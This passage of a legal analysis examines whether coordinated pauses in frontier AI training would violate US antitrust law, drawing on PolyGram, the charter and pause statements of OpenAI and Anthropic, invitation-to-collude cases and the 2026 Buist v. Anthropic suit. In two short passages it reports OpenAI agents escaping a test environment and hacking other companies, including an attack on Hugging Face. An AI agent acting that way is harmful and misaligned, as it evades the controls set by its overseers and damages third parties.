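2. Does the restraint limit what the members do outside the project? If it only settles how the project itself operates, the ancillary restraint test does not apply, and the court considers whether the project as a whole is lawful.
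3. Does the restraint help the project work better or produce more? New McDonald's restaurants sell more food, but Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that this didn't show that the hiring rule had anything to do with it. The rule might merely have raised profits.
4. Is the restraint reasonably necessary, given its breadth and length? Easterbrook asked why the rule covered the whole country when people look for restaurant jobs locally, and why its length had no link to the time a restaurant needs to recover its training costs.
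5. Is the restraint part of a plan to control the market? Taft thought that such a restraint was illegal even if it was ancillary in form.

The judges in the two cases differed on how strictly to test necessity. The Ninth Circuit accepted a condition with no end date because the condition had helped the collaboration when the agencies adopted it. The court also left the question of whether something less restrictive would have worked to the rule-of-reason analysis. In the McDonald's case, Judge Kenneth Ripple wrote separately that excessive scope or duration might by itself defeat the defence.

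The companies have to prove that a restraint is ancillary. Werden thinks this burden is fairly light, because they need only show that the venture had a significant problem and that the restraint was a sensible response. But a plaintiff's complaint doesn't have to answer the defence in advance, so developers could rarely get a case dismissed at the start by pointing to their laboratory. Even if they proved that a pause was ancillary, a court would still judge it under the rule of reason.

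### The Three Tenors moratorium

José Carreras, Plácido Domingo and Luciano Pavarotti sang together at the football World Cups of 1990, 1994 and 1998. PolyGram sold the recording of the first concert, which became one of the best-selling classical albums ever, and Warner sold the second. In late 1997 the companies agreed to distribute the third together and split the worldwide profit or loss equally. Their contract let each company keep selling its earlier album as it liked.

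The FTC found that PolyGram and Warner worried the new recording would be less original and appealing than the old ones. In January 1998 someone from PolyGram suggested an "advertising moratorium" around the release. In June the concert's promoter told the companies that much of the programme would repeat the earlier concerts. By the time the tenors sang in Paris in July, the companies had agreed in letters not to discount or advertise the 1990 and 1994 albums from 1 August to 15 October.

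About a week after the concert, a senior marketing director at PolyGram circulated a memo denying that the agreement existed. The director had already described it to the company's general counsel. In August, Warner sent PolyGram a letter repudiating the restrictions. Privately, executives at both companies assured each other that they would keep to the deal, and they mostly did.

The FTC brought complaints in 2001. Warner settled, while PolyGram litigated and lost at every stage, ending with the D.C. Circuit's decision in *Polygram Holding, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Federal Trade Commission, Respondent* (2005).

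### Why the joint album did not save it

Chief Judge Douglas Ginsburg did not apply the per se rule. He presumed the moratorium unlawful because of its "close family resemblance" to practices that courts already condemn, in this case price fixing. PolyGram could rebut the presumption by giving a plausible reason why the moratorium would not hurt customers, or would bring them an offsetting competitive benefit. Without such a reason, the FTC did not have to prove actual harm. An agreement to stop training resembles an output limit at least as closely, so developers who avoided the per se rule might well face the same presumption.

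PolyGram's reason was to prevent free riding. Advertisements for the new album would remind people of the Three Tenors, and some of them would buy a cheaper old album instead. PolyGram said each company would then have less reason to promote the new album, and that the two might never make a boxed set or a greatest-hits collection.

Ginsburg thought PolyGram's free-riding argument had some force at first glance. But the old albums were not part of the venture, and what PolyGram called free riding was ordinary competition between them and the new album. He asked why, if that justified the moratorium, the two companies couldn't stop competing on all their records while they promoted the new one.

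Ginsburg borrowed an example from the FTC. When General Motors advertises a new sport utility vehicle, rival manufacturers may sell more of their own. But General Motors and its rivals can't agree to limit discounts and advertising on existing models, even if one of the rivals is a partner in making the new one. A restraint isn't justified just because it makes a new product more profitable. He doubted that customers gain at all from a product that can succeed only if its makers suppress older ones.

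Unlike the moving firms, which as Atlas's agents were using services Atlas had paid for, PolyGram and Warner were each selling an album they had made before the venture existed. The timing also looked bad, because they negotiated the moratorium separately after signing a contract that left them free to compete. The moratorium's short length did not help PolyGram.

After *PolyGram*, some commentators concluded that no limit on competition outside a venture could count as ancillary. Werden disagrees, because Ginsburg's panel is unlikely to have silently overruled *Rothery*, and the Supreme Court said the next year that the ancillary restraints doctrine does cover "nonventure activities". That seems right. *PolyGram* does not rule out a pause attached to a joint project, but the developers would have to say what the project gains from the pause besides relief from competition.

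### Three Supreme Court cases about joint selling

In *Broadcast Music, Inc. v. Columbia Broadcasting System* (1979), usually called *BMI*, composers had pooled their songs through two organisations. Each sold broadcasters a blanket licence to play everything in its catalogue for a set period at one price. This was literally price fixing among composers, but, as *Rothery* recounts, the Court declined to condemn it on that basis alone and sent the case back for a fuller inquiry. No composer could offer such a licence alone, and composers could still license their songs individually.

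AI developers could do something similar with a joint safety certificate. Customers could compare all the members' models on the same tests, which no single company could arrange. The developers would have to agree on the tests and probably on the fee, but they would not need to stop training.

In *Texaco Inc. v. Dagher* (2006), Texaco and Shell had combined their American refining and marketing in a joint venture, which sold both brands of gasoline at the same price. An appeals court thought this might be illegal per se, because nobody had explained how a single price helped the venture. The Supreme Court reversed, because the two companies no longer competed in that market and setting the price of its own goods was the venture's "core activity". By the same reasoning, if developers lawfully combined all their frontier training in one company, that company's decision not to train a larger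 model would not be an agreement between competitors.

The companies must actually combine, though. In *American Needle v. National Football League* (2010), the league's 32 teams licensed their logos through a jointly owned company, which gave Reebok an exclusive licence to make caps. A cap maker that had lost its licence sued. The teams argued that they licensed their logos as a single business. The Court unanimously disagreed, because each team owned its own trademarks and could have licensed them in competition with the others. It left the lower courts to judge the arrangement under the rule of reason.

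Developers that remained separate companies could not avoid Section 1 by creating a joint subsidiary to set their training schedules. Their position would be like that of the football teams, not that of Texaco and Shell.

### A joint safety laboratory

Suppose four leading developers set up a laboratory to study how to detect deceptive models. They give it money and 200 researchers, and agree that none of them will train a model above a set size until the laboratory reports its findings.

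The laboratory is a legitimate project, and the limit on training clearly applies to what its members do outside it. It is harder to show that the limit helps the laboratory do its work.

The four developers might say that none of them would lend its best researchers while the others raced ahead. But they would be protecting themselves against competition that existed before the laboratory did, and PolyGram lost with that argument. AMN, in the nursing case, also would have been less willing to collaborate without protection, but the risk it faced was that a partner would abuse the collaboration by raiding its staff.

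They could also say that the researchers need a fixed target, because a method that works on today's models may fail on next year's. This is a better argument because it concerns the research itself. But the laboratory can study unchanged copies of today's models for as long as it likes. If its methods have to work on larger models, it will need larger models to test them on, and the halt would prevent anyone from making these.

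The remaining reason, and the one most supporters of a pause would give, is that the next models could be dangerous before the laboratory knows how to check them. Even if this is right and the world might need a pause, it doesn't show that the laboratory needs one to do its work, so it is the same safety defence the engineers made.

The developers' size weakens their case. Atlas was a small part of its industry, but if four leading developers stop, few others may be able to train at that level. A plaintiff could then cite Taft's warning about plans to control a market. A court would therefore probably treat this halt as a naked restraint, or at least presume it unlawful.

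### Changing the facts

The answer could change if the halt resulted from what the members contributed. Suppose each developer lends the laboratory most of its chips for four months so that the researchers can run very large experiments. Large commercial training runs would stop because the chips were in use. This arrangement looks more like that of Taft's partners, who owed their firm their whole effort. The court would ask how many chips the experiments needed. If the laboratory used a tenth of them and left the rest idle, the loan would be another form of output limit.

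If the four trained one model together and sold it jointly, they could decide how large to make it and when to release it as part of the venture, just as Texaco and Shell could set the price of their gasoline. A promise not to train larger models separately would still restrain their work outside the venture. That restraint might be ancillary if each partner would otherwise use the venture's methods in a rival model, but not if its purpose was to stop the partners' own models from outselling the shared one.

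A long halt is harder to tie to the research than a short one. The developers could justify six weeks if a planned set of tests takes six weeks. A halt "until the laboratory reports" is riskier, because the members control the laboratory and could delay the report. The Ninth Circuit has tolerated an unlimited term, which would help them somewhat, but an agreement made after the laboratory had finished its work would be very hard to defend. In an earlier case, former law partners had agreed indefinitely not to advertise in each other's territory. The Ninth Circuit distinguished that case because the partnership was over and the agreement no longer supported any collaboration.

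The breadth of the ban on outside work probably matters most. A member could reasonably promise not to use another member's confidential test results in its own training. Members could also agree not to alter a model while the laboratory examined it, since the results would mean little if the model kept changing. Either promise would probably qualify as ancillary because it protects the joint work and leaves the developers free to continue their other training, but that freedom also means neither promise would pause much training.

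### The 1984 research statute

Congress has given joint research some protection. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 requires courts to judge a covered venture under the rule of reason. A 1993 law extended the act to joint production and renamed it the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. If the members notify the Justice Department and the FTC, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual loss, not treble damages. A venture that wins may be able to recover its lawyers' fees.

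The statute covers projects like a safety laboratory. Felstead thinks joint attack tests on models and the exchange of technical benchmarks would probably qualify. But the guarantee of rule of reason treatment applies to companies "making or performing a contract", so developers who cooperated informally might not get it.

Even when the statute covers a venture, it excludes several kinds of agreement, including those that restrict how members market or provide their products. An agreement to hold back a finished model would be one of these. Felstead concludes that a development pause may therefore have no protection.

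Another exclusion applies even more directly to a halt to training. The statute does not cover an agreement that restricts a member's other research and development, unless the restriction is reasonably required to prevent misuse of the venture's results or of information that members contributed. Under that exception, the laboratory could temporarily keep a researcher who had studied a rival's unreleased model off their own employer's training team, but the statute would not protect a promise that the employer would stop all training.

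A promise that falls outside the statute can still be legal. The developers could argue that it is ancillary under the ordinary test, but they would face treble damages if they lost. A plaintiff would also point out that Congress considered limits on members' outside research and chose to protect only a narrow group of those limits.

The agencies could give developers more reassurance through guidance. In February 2026 they asked for comments on replacing their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which they had withdrawn in December 2024. Abbott (2026), in *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, urged them to presume that genuine AI research ventures are good for competition, and to create safe harbours covering joint safety testing. Abbott, a former general counsel of the FTC, would protect a research venture only if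 its restraints were reasonably necessary and its members could still compete independently when selling products. Even this proposal, which favours collaboration, would not cover a general halt, because it excludes naked agreements on output.

### One frontier project

In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed going further than a shared laboratory, with a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only body in the world allowed to build advanced AI. Governments would create it and ban everyone else's work, so it would not depend on a contract between companies. But companies could also combine their frontier work themselves, and OpenAI's promise to assist a rival that gets close to artificial general intelligence might lead to a smaller combined project.

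If the combination were complete, the legal problem would be the merger rather than the pause. Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition, and the Supreme Court has applied it to joint ventures as well as full mergers. Bork noted in *Rothery* that this test is much stricter than the rule of reason, because Congress wanted to stop monopolies before they formed.

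Enforcers start by measuring concentration. They square each company's market share and add up the results. The moving industry scored about 520 in Bork's case, and the Justice Department counted anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Suppose four AI developers each have 20 per cent of a market and four smaller ones have 5 per cent each. The score is 1,700, and it rises to 6,500 if the four large ones combine. Under the agencies' 2023 guidelines, a merger is presumed illegal if it raises the score by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800.

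The companies could try to rebut that presumption by showing that they would build better models together, perhaps because none of them could afford the next training run alone. But if they were combining to slow down, they would be planning to build less than they would have separately, and an enforcer would probably treat their safety case as evidence against the merger. Their defense might be stronger if they shared only the underlying model and kept competing on the products built with it, though customers would still lose the competition to train the best model.

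The agencies could decide not to challenge the deal, perhaps in return for a promise to license the model to outsiders, though other plaintiffs could still sue. A merger is also much harder to reverse than a pause. Four developers can all resume training after a six-month pause, but if they have merged their staff, chips and models, there may be no practical way to restore four competitors.

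## OpenAI's charter and Anthropic's offer to pause if rivals do

Some developers have said publicly that they would stop or slow down if a competitor met certain conditions. OpenAI made a promise of this kind in 2018, and Anthropic made a looser one in June 2026. Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement, and neither company had one with a rival when it made its statement. The legal question becomes harder once competitors have heard the statement and can respond to it.

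### The charter clause

In April 2018 OpenAI published a charter for its work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any other "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It would settle the details in "case-by-case agreements", but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

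OpenAI named nobody to judge a rival's values or chances of success, so presumably OpenAI would judge both. OpenAI cited the clause again in *Planning for AGI and beyond* as one of the ways it had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome.

It is unclear whether the promise still stands. The charter was still on OpenAI's website, with the clause, on 24 June 2026, but two months earlier the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had published five new principles that left the clause out. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote only that OpenAI expected to need to work at times with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer competitor. In its public policy agenda of June 2026, OpenAI said the five new principles guide its work.

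OpenAI does not seem to have announced a repeal of the clause, although Altman promised to be open about changes to the company's operating principles. OpenAI still publishes the clause but probably no longer bases its plans on it.

### Stepping aside for a rival

Hua and Belfield analysed the clause under European law in 2021 and thought that the ban on anticompetitive agreements did not cover a promise OpenAI made alone. OpenAI could also carry out part of the promise without making an agreement, if it decided that a rival had met the trigger and moved its own researchers from building AGI to safety work without consulting anyone.

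They saw more danger if other developers published matching clauses. Regulators might then infer a common understanding, and the companies would be in breach from the moment they reached it, even if nobody ever came close to AGI. They advised OpenAI not to contact competitors to persuade them to copy the clause.

OpenAI can't keep the whole promise alone, though, because it can hardly assist a rival that hasn't agreed to be helped. Once the two companies settle terms, they have an agreement in which one competitor leaves the market to the other.

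The US Supreme Court struck down a similar arrangement in *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia* (1990). BRG and Harcourt Brace Jovanovich had competed to sell bar exam preparation courses in Georgia. In 1980 Harcourt agreed to stop competing there and to let BRG use its course materials and brand in the state, in return for a share of the revenue. BRG agreed to stay out of Harcourt's markets elsewhere. The price of BRG's course soon rose from $150 to more than $400. The lower courts ruled for the companies, partly because the companies had not divided a market in which both continued to sell. The Supreme Court reversed without hearing argument and held the agreement unlawful on its face.

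In the charter's terms, Harcourt had stopped competing with BRG and started assisting it, but the assistance did not make their agreement lawful. If OpenAI left frontier training to a rival in return for a share of its revenue or access to its models, a plaintiff would cite *Palmer* first. OpenAI might have a better argument if it asked for nothing, since BRG had made a promise in return. But an agreement can be unlawful even if only one company promises to stop competing, and customers would have one fewer developer to choose from either way.

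OpenAI could more easily defend a genuine joint venture, in which its promise not to run a competing programme would be an ancillary restraint. Hua and Belfield thought that joint research causes least concern when neither partner could have done the work alone, and most when both are close to finishing and few other contenders remain. The charter's trigger is badly timed by this standard, because it would bring the companies together when one of them may be within two years of success. Hua and Belfield recommended cooperating earlier and leaving some viable competitors outside the deal, but acknowledged that a deal with more outside competitors, though legally safer, does less to slow the race.

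If OpenAI instead sold its models to the rival or merged with it, the deal would be subject to the stricter merger test in Section 7 of the Clayton Act.

### Anthropic's offer

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. The essay reports that Anthropic's model, Claude, was already writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase. Favaro and Clark thought it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause frontier development. They wrote that if developers could reliably check on each other, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too.

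Their conditions were that several well-resourced developers, in more than one country, stop on the same terms, and that each be able to confirm that the others had stopped. The plan would also have to specify what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Companies would be tempted to continue in secret to take the lead, and training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. A company could pause alone immediately, but they thought this would achieve much less and mainly change who was in front.

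The offer is weaker than OpenAI's old promise. Anthropic wrote that it "expects" to pause, not that it will, and only if somebody first builds a way to verify that rivals have paused. But the company also said it would help to build this and would organise conversations that included other AI companies. Felstead notes that a market leader was declaring itself prepared to halt its most lucrative products if its competitors did the same. He thinks that even if the developers solve the verification problem, Anthropic's lawyers may have good reason to advise against a coordinated pause.

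### Statements from other companies

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had already said something similar. At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked him whether he would advocate a pause in work on bigger models, to let regulation and society catch up, if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause too. "I think so," he answered, according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* reports that he also said a pause would need international collaboration. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said an enforceable agreement of this kind would be very hard to get.

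*Pacing the Frontier*, the staff statement of July 2026, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing the automation of AI research. It said each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" that automation. It did not offer a pause or ask any company to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the tools as something to use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary. The statement had 1,324 signatures by 2 August (Willison, 2026).

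In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists senior figures among the letter's signers, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies. Geoff Penington, a signer from OpenAI, remarked that coordinating a slowdown would raise antitrust issues.

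Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's language and that he had talked to White House officials about the "need" to pace AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. OpenAI had recently paused some training voluntarily after its AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies.

In November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further and proposed that developers agree on capability limits, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

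### Invitations to collude

Most of these statements are lawful public speech. An executive may say that AI is moving too fast, and companies may jointly ask for a law to slow it down. The antitrust risk grows when a company tells its competitors what it will do if they cooperate, because the FTC can challenge an invitation to collude even if nobody accepts it.

The closest example is the Valassis case of 2006. Valassis and News America were the only two publishers of the coupon booklets that came with American newspapers, and a price war had cut prices by nearly 20 per cent in three years. According to the FTC, Valassis said on its July 2004 quarterly call with investors that it would stop competing for News America's customers only if News America left Valassis's customers alone. It also proposed returning to the old price of $6 a page per thousand booklets. The law firm Cahill describes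 a plan to monitor whether News America was cooperating, and quotes the Valassis chief executive's warning that otherwise "we will go back to our previous strategy".

Investors are entitled to hear about a company's plans, so executives have to be able to discuss strategy on these calls. But the FTC thought Valassis had gone far beyond normal guidance because it had described the terms of its offer "with precision". The FTC also alleged that Valassis wanted to facilitate collusion and had no legitimate business purpose for what it said, and Valassis settled.

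U-Haul, the truck rental company, settled a similar case in 2010. According to the FTC, U-Haul and its closest competitor, Budget, had more than 70 per cent of the American market for one-way, self-drive truck rentals. In 2006 U-Haul's chief executive, Edward Shoen, complained in a company memo that Budget was undercutting U-Haul. He told managers to beat Budget's prices or go up to a fair rate, and "Whatever you do, LET BUDGET KNOW", according to the Los Angeles Times (2010). Two years later he told analysts that U-Haul would keep its rates up as long as Budget did not cut prices to take market share. He said Budget could stay 3 to 5 per cent cheaper, according to Auto Rental News' *U-Haul Settles FTC Charges of Price Fixing*.

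U-Haul paid no fine and admitted nothing, but accepted a 20-year order against inviting collusion. Leibowitz, Kovacic and Rosch (2010), three FTC commissioners, explained in a joint statement that the charge rested on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair methods of competition, not on the Sherman Act. Private plaintiffs can't sue under Section 5, so an offer that nobody accepts is unlikely to lead to treble damages.

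A public offer to pause could also lead to a more serious charge, attempted monopolisation under Section 2 of the Sherman Act. In 1982 the president of American Airlines telephoned the head of Braniff, a competing airline, and proposed that both raise their fares by 20 per cent. The head of Braniff, who was recording the call, refused. The Fifth Circuit held in 1984 that the proposal could be attempted monopolisation, because the two airlines together would have controlled most of the traffic at their shared hub. The leading AI developers also hold most of their market. But a judge applying that case to a public essay would have to find that its writer intended to gain monopoly power, which would be difficult for a statement about losing control of AI.

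Anthropic's June offer resembles these cases in some ways. It was conditional on competitors doing the same, the competitors were few, and Anthropic wanted a way to check on them. But Anthropic did not specify a date, the size of a training run or a competitor. It also made the offer in a long essay about a danger that governments and the public have reasons to hear about, so it is hard to argue that the offer had no legitimate purpose. The FTC probably could not treat it as an invitation to collude without also threatening a lot of ordinary debate about AI policy.

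### When rivals act alike

If a competitor responds by pausing, the legal question is whether the two companies have an agreement. They may only be engaged in conscious parallelism, which is legal. For example, two petrol stations on the same corner usually charge about the same because each owner can see the other's sign, and a court could hardly order them to ignore it. Similarly, if OpenAI delays a model and Google relaxes its own schedule because it faces less pressure, neither has agreed to anything.

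In *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954), several film distributors had each refused to let a cinema in suburban Baltimore show new releases at the same time as downtown cinemas. The Supreme Court held that parallel refusals do not by themselves prove a conspiracy. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), it ended a case at the pleading stage. Regional telephone companies had stayed out of each other's territories, and one chief executive had told a newspaper that competing in another company's territory might be a quick way to make money but "that doesn't make it right". The Court thought the companies had obvious reasons to stay in their own territories even without an agreement.

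To get past *Twombly*, plaintiffs look for "plus factors", facts that make an agreement more likely than independent choice. One of the most important is that the defendant did something that would have been against its interests unless its competitors did the same.

This is awkward for AI developers, because they have been saying for some time that a company that pauses alone falls behind. If several of them stopped training within a few weeks of each other, a plaintiff would quote the July statement about pressure not to slow unilaterally and Anthropic's view that a pause by one company would achieve little. Both would suggest that each company stopped because it knew the others would. The Supreme Court relied partly on similar reasoning in *Interstate Circuit*, the case about the cinema chain's letter to eight distributors, where a distributor that imposed the restrictions alone risked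 losing business to the others.

A developer could answer with evidence that it had its own reasons to pause. OpenAI's training pause in July, for example, followed a serious security failure at the company, so it made sense whatever the other developers did. If Anthropic had found a similar fault and paused a week later, the two pauses would have been parallel, but each company could have explained its own. The plaintiff would have had a much better case if Anthropic had paused without finding anything wrong and cited its June offer as the reason.

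### Public announcements as signals

Competitors can also coordinate through announcements, without ever meeting. Courts find this hard, because the same announcement may inform customers and reassure competitors.

In *In re Petroleum Products Antitrust Litigation* (1990), states accused oil companies of using press releases about dealer prices and discounts to coordinate what they charged. The trial judge ruled for the companies, but the Ninth Circuit reversed because a jury could conclude that the announcements did little except help the companies follow each other's prices. The court did not think that making the information public was enough to make the exchange lawful.

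*In re Text Messaging Antitrust Litigation* (2015) reached the opposite result. Four mobile carriers had each raised the price of a single text message, and an executive at one of them had called the increase collusive in an email. Judge Richard Posner, writing for the Seventh Circuit, thought the email could refer to tacit collusion, in which firms raise prices expecting others to follow. Doing so without an agreement is legal, even if customers are worse off. The carriers had an opportunity to agree at trade association meetings, but there was too little evidence that they did.

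An AI developer would prefer to rely on *Text Messaging*, and on most facts it could. A company that announces its own pause gives customers and investors information they need. The oil case becomes more relevant if the announcement includes details that only a competitor could use, such as the date by which others must respond. *Buist v. Anthropic* concerns a later exchange between developers' leaders in September 2026. Subscribers argue in that case that the leaders went beyond talking and reached an agreement.

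European enforcers have also treated public statements as a way to coordinate. Hua and Belfield cite a 2016 case about container shipping lines that announced price increases in advance. The European Commission took the preliminary view that these announcements could signal the lines' intentions and weaken their incentive to compete, even without secret contact.

### The features that make a pledge useful

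Hassabis's answer carries the least legal risk of the four statements. He was responding to a journalist's hypothetical question, and a competitor who wanted to accept would not have known what to do next. For the same reasons, his answer did nothing to slow the race. The July statement carries similarly little risk because it is a request to the government, although it may become evidence against the signers' employers in a later case.

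The charter clause has a more specific trigger than Anthropic's offer, so a rival can tell roughly when OpenAI would step aside, and OpenAI's staff can hold the company to its commitment. But a trigger also gives competitors a common point at which to change their behaviour, which is what the FTC objected to about Valassis's price. Unlike Valassis, OpenAI did not ask the rival to stop competing in return, so most of the clause's risk lies in the agreement that would follow.

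Anthropic offered to pause only if others did. A developer that fears losing its lead can hardly promise more, and competitors have little reason to respond to a company that will pause whatever they do. But this condition also makes the statement an offer. If OpenAI had replied that it accepted, a court would have had much less need to infer an agreement from later conduct, though the two companies would still have had to settle what they were agreeing to.

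Verification causes a further problem. Anthropic was sensible to ask for proof, because no developer would trust a pause it could not check. But cartels also need proof, because each member gains by secretly selling more than it promised. The request could also lead competitors to show each other their training schedules and chip use, which would help them coordinate even after the pause ended. Companies could reduce that risk by sending the information to an independent inspector who reports only whether each company has complied, but the inspector would still be enforcing an agreement to stop.

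Suppose Anthropic had instead announced that it would start no training run above a stated size after 1 March if OpenAI and Google said the same by 15 February and admitted inspectors. Its competitors would have known exactly what to do, and the pause might have worked. But the announcement would have been about as precise as Valassis's, and if the two companies had complied, a plaintiff could have cited *Interstate Circuit* to argue that they had accepted Anthropic's offer by their conduct.

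Anthropic could lower the risk by making a promise that does not depend on competitors, such as not training a larger model until its current one passes the company's own safety tests. Other developers could make similar promises for their own reasons. Hua and Belfield suggest that companies with such clauses each decide for themselves how to carry them out and avoid discussing the details with each other. This is good legal advice, but a developer that followed it would not know how long its competitors meant to stop, or whether they had decided that their promise did not apply.

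## Buist v. Anthropic: the 2026 lawsuit over an alleged slowdown agreement

A public proposal to slow down carries more legal risk once competitors respond to it. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly proposed a slowdown, and the heads of three competing developers replied the same day. Within a week, four customers of these companies sued. No court had decided the merits of *Buist v. Anthropic* by early December 2026, so the alleged agreement remained unproven.

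### The essay and the replies

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on Saturday 12 September, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, which Amodei feared could outrun people's ability to control it. The second was an attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack alarmed him, and he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

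His plan had three stages, which he said developers and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each developer gives outside evaluators the kind of continuing access that employees have, so that they can check its safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its competitors did.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Developers in democratic countries settle common safety standards and "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei acknowledged that some of this would be legally difficult and would need government support.
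3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

He wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. But he thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time well. He also asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover certain safety conversations.

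Sam Altman said that day that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, posted "Dario is right" (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also replied in agreement (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*).

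Two days later Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. He also wrote that pacing is not stopping (Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman*). The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, sets out this order of events and describes it as central to the case.

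### What the subscribers allege

On 18 September, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They want to represent a nationwide class of paying subscribers to those services.

The plaintiffs allege that the four companies made a horizontal agreement to improve their competing products more slowly, in violation of Section 1. They seek treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial. *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an analysis labelled as the work of ChatGPT-5.6, gives the case number as 3:26-cv-10693 and describes the theory as one of restricted output. On that theory, the companies agreed how quickly their models would become more capable, much as manufacturers might agree how many goods to make. The alleged injury is that subscribers keep paying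 for products that improve more slowly than they would have under competition.

The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself or, according to the Associated Press, to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They also don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between for-profit companies control its safety. The two sides more or less agree that the technology is dangerous, but disagree about who may decide how fast it advances.

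This was a sensible way to frame the case. Under the engineers' case of 1978, a sincere agreement to restrain competition can be just as illegal as an insincere one, so the plaintiffs gain little by proving that the executives were insincere. Proving it would also require private documents they don't have.

The plaintiffs' evidence comes almost entirely from executives' public statements and press reports. They write that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They have no internal documents, confidential witnesses or minutes of meetings.

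### Getting past Twombly

The defendants would naturally start by asking the judge to dismiss the case under *Twombly*, the telephone case. That was also a class action by subscribers, and their complaint named no particular time, place or person for the alleged agreement. The Supreme Court held that a complaint must contain enough facts to suggest that the defendants actually agreed, not just facts that fit independent decisions equally well. The judge assumes the alleged facts are true when applying this test.

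The justices were thinking partly of cost. Once a case passes this stage, the plaintiffs can demand documents and question executives under oath, and a defendant may settle a weak case just to avoid the expense.

Plaintiffs who allege parallel conduct try to meet the standard with plus factors. The Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind the court hearing *Buist*, read these factors strictly in *In re Musical Instruments and Equipment Antitrust Litigation* (2015). Several guitar makers had adopted similar limits on advertised prices under pressure from Guitar Center, a large retailer, and had met at trade association events. The court upheld the dismissal, reasoning that companies in a concentrated market nearly always have a motive to conspire and that attending meetings where people exchange information does not suggest an illegal agreement.

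The AI subscribers have stronger evidence than the guitar buyers did. They can name the executives and the dates, and they can quote Amodei's remark that a coordinated strategy would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The remark implies that a company slowing alone would sacrifice some advantage, which supports the plus factor of acting against one's own interest. Lehane also confirmed direct work among three competitors on a subject close to the alleged agreement, which is stronger evidence than attendance at the same trade fair.

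But the subscribers have little evidence of coordinated conduct, which is where most conspiracy cases begin. Usually customers notice that competitors' prices have moved together and have to guess what the executives said to each other. Here the executives' statements are already known. OpenAI had delayed its Astra model the week before the essay, but Gibson reports that it did so to strengthen safeguards and meet a cybersecurity threshold. That is an independent reason, and the delay came before the public exchange in which, according to the plaintiffs, most of the coordination took place.

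Plus factors, such as a motive and meetings, matter less here than they usually do. If the public statements amount to an agreement, the plaintiffs have direct evidence and don't need to infer one from parallel behaviour. If the statements don't amount to an agreement, the plus factors probably won't be enough to prove one.

### Agreeing with Amodei, and agreeing to slow down

The Supreme Court said in *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984) that an antitrust agreement requires "a conscious commitment to a common scheme". Musk's post does not look like a commitment. He publicly endorsed Amodei's view, which he had expressed in his own way for years, but he didn't say that SpaceXAI would do anything. If such a post were enough to prove an agreement, executives could hardly endorse each other's opinions about their industry.

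Altman's first reply is better evidence because he said what OpenAI would do. It is the clearest acceptance in the exchange, but he was matching Anthropic's promise about evaluators, the part of the plan that restrains competition least. A company can admit evaluators and still train as fast as before.

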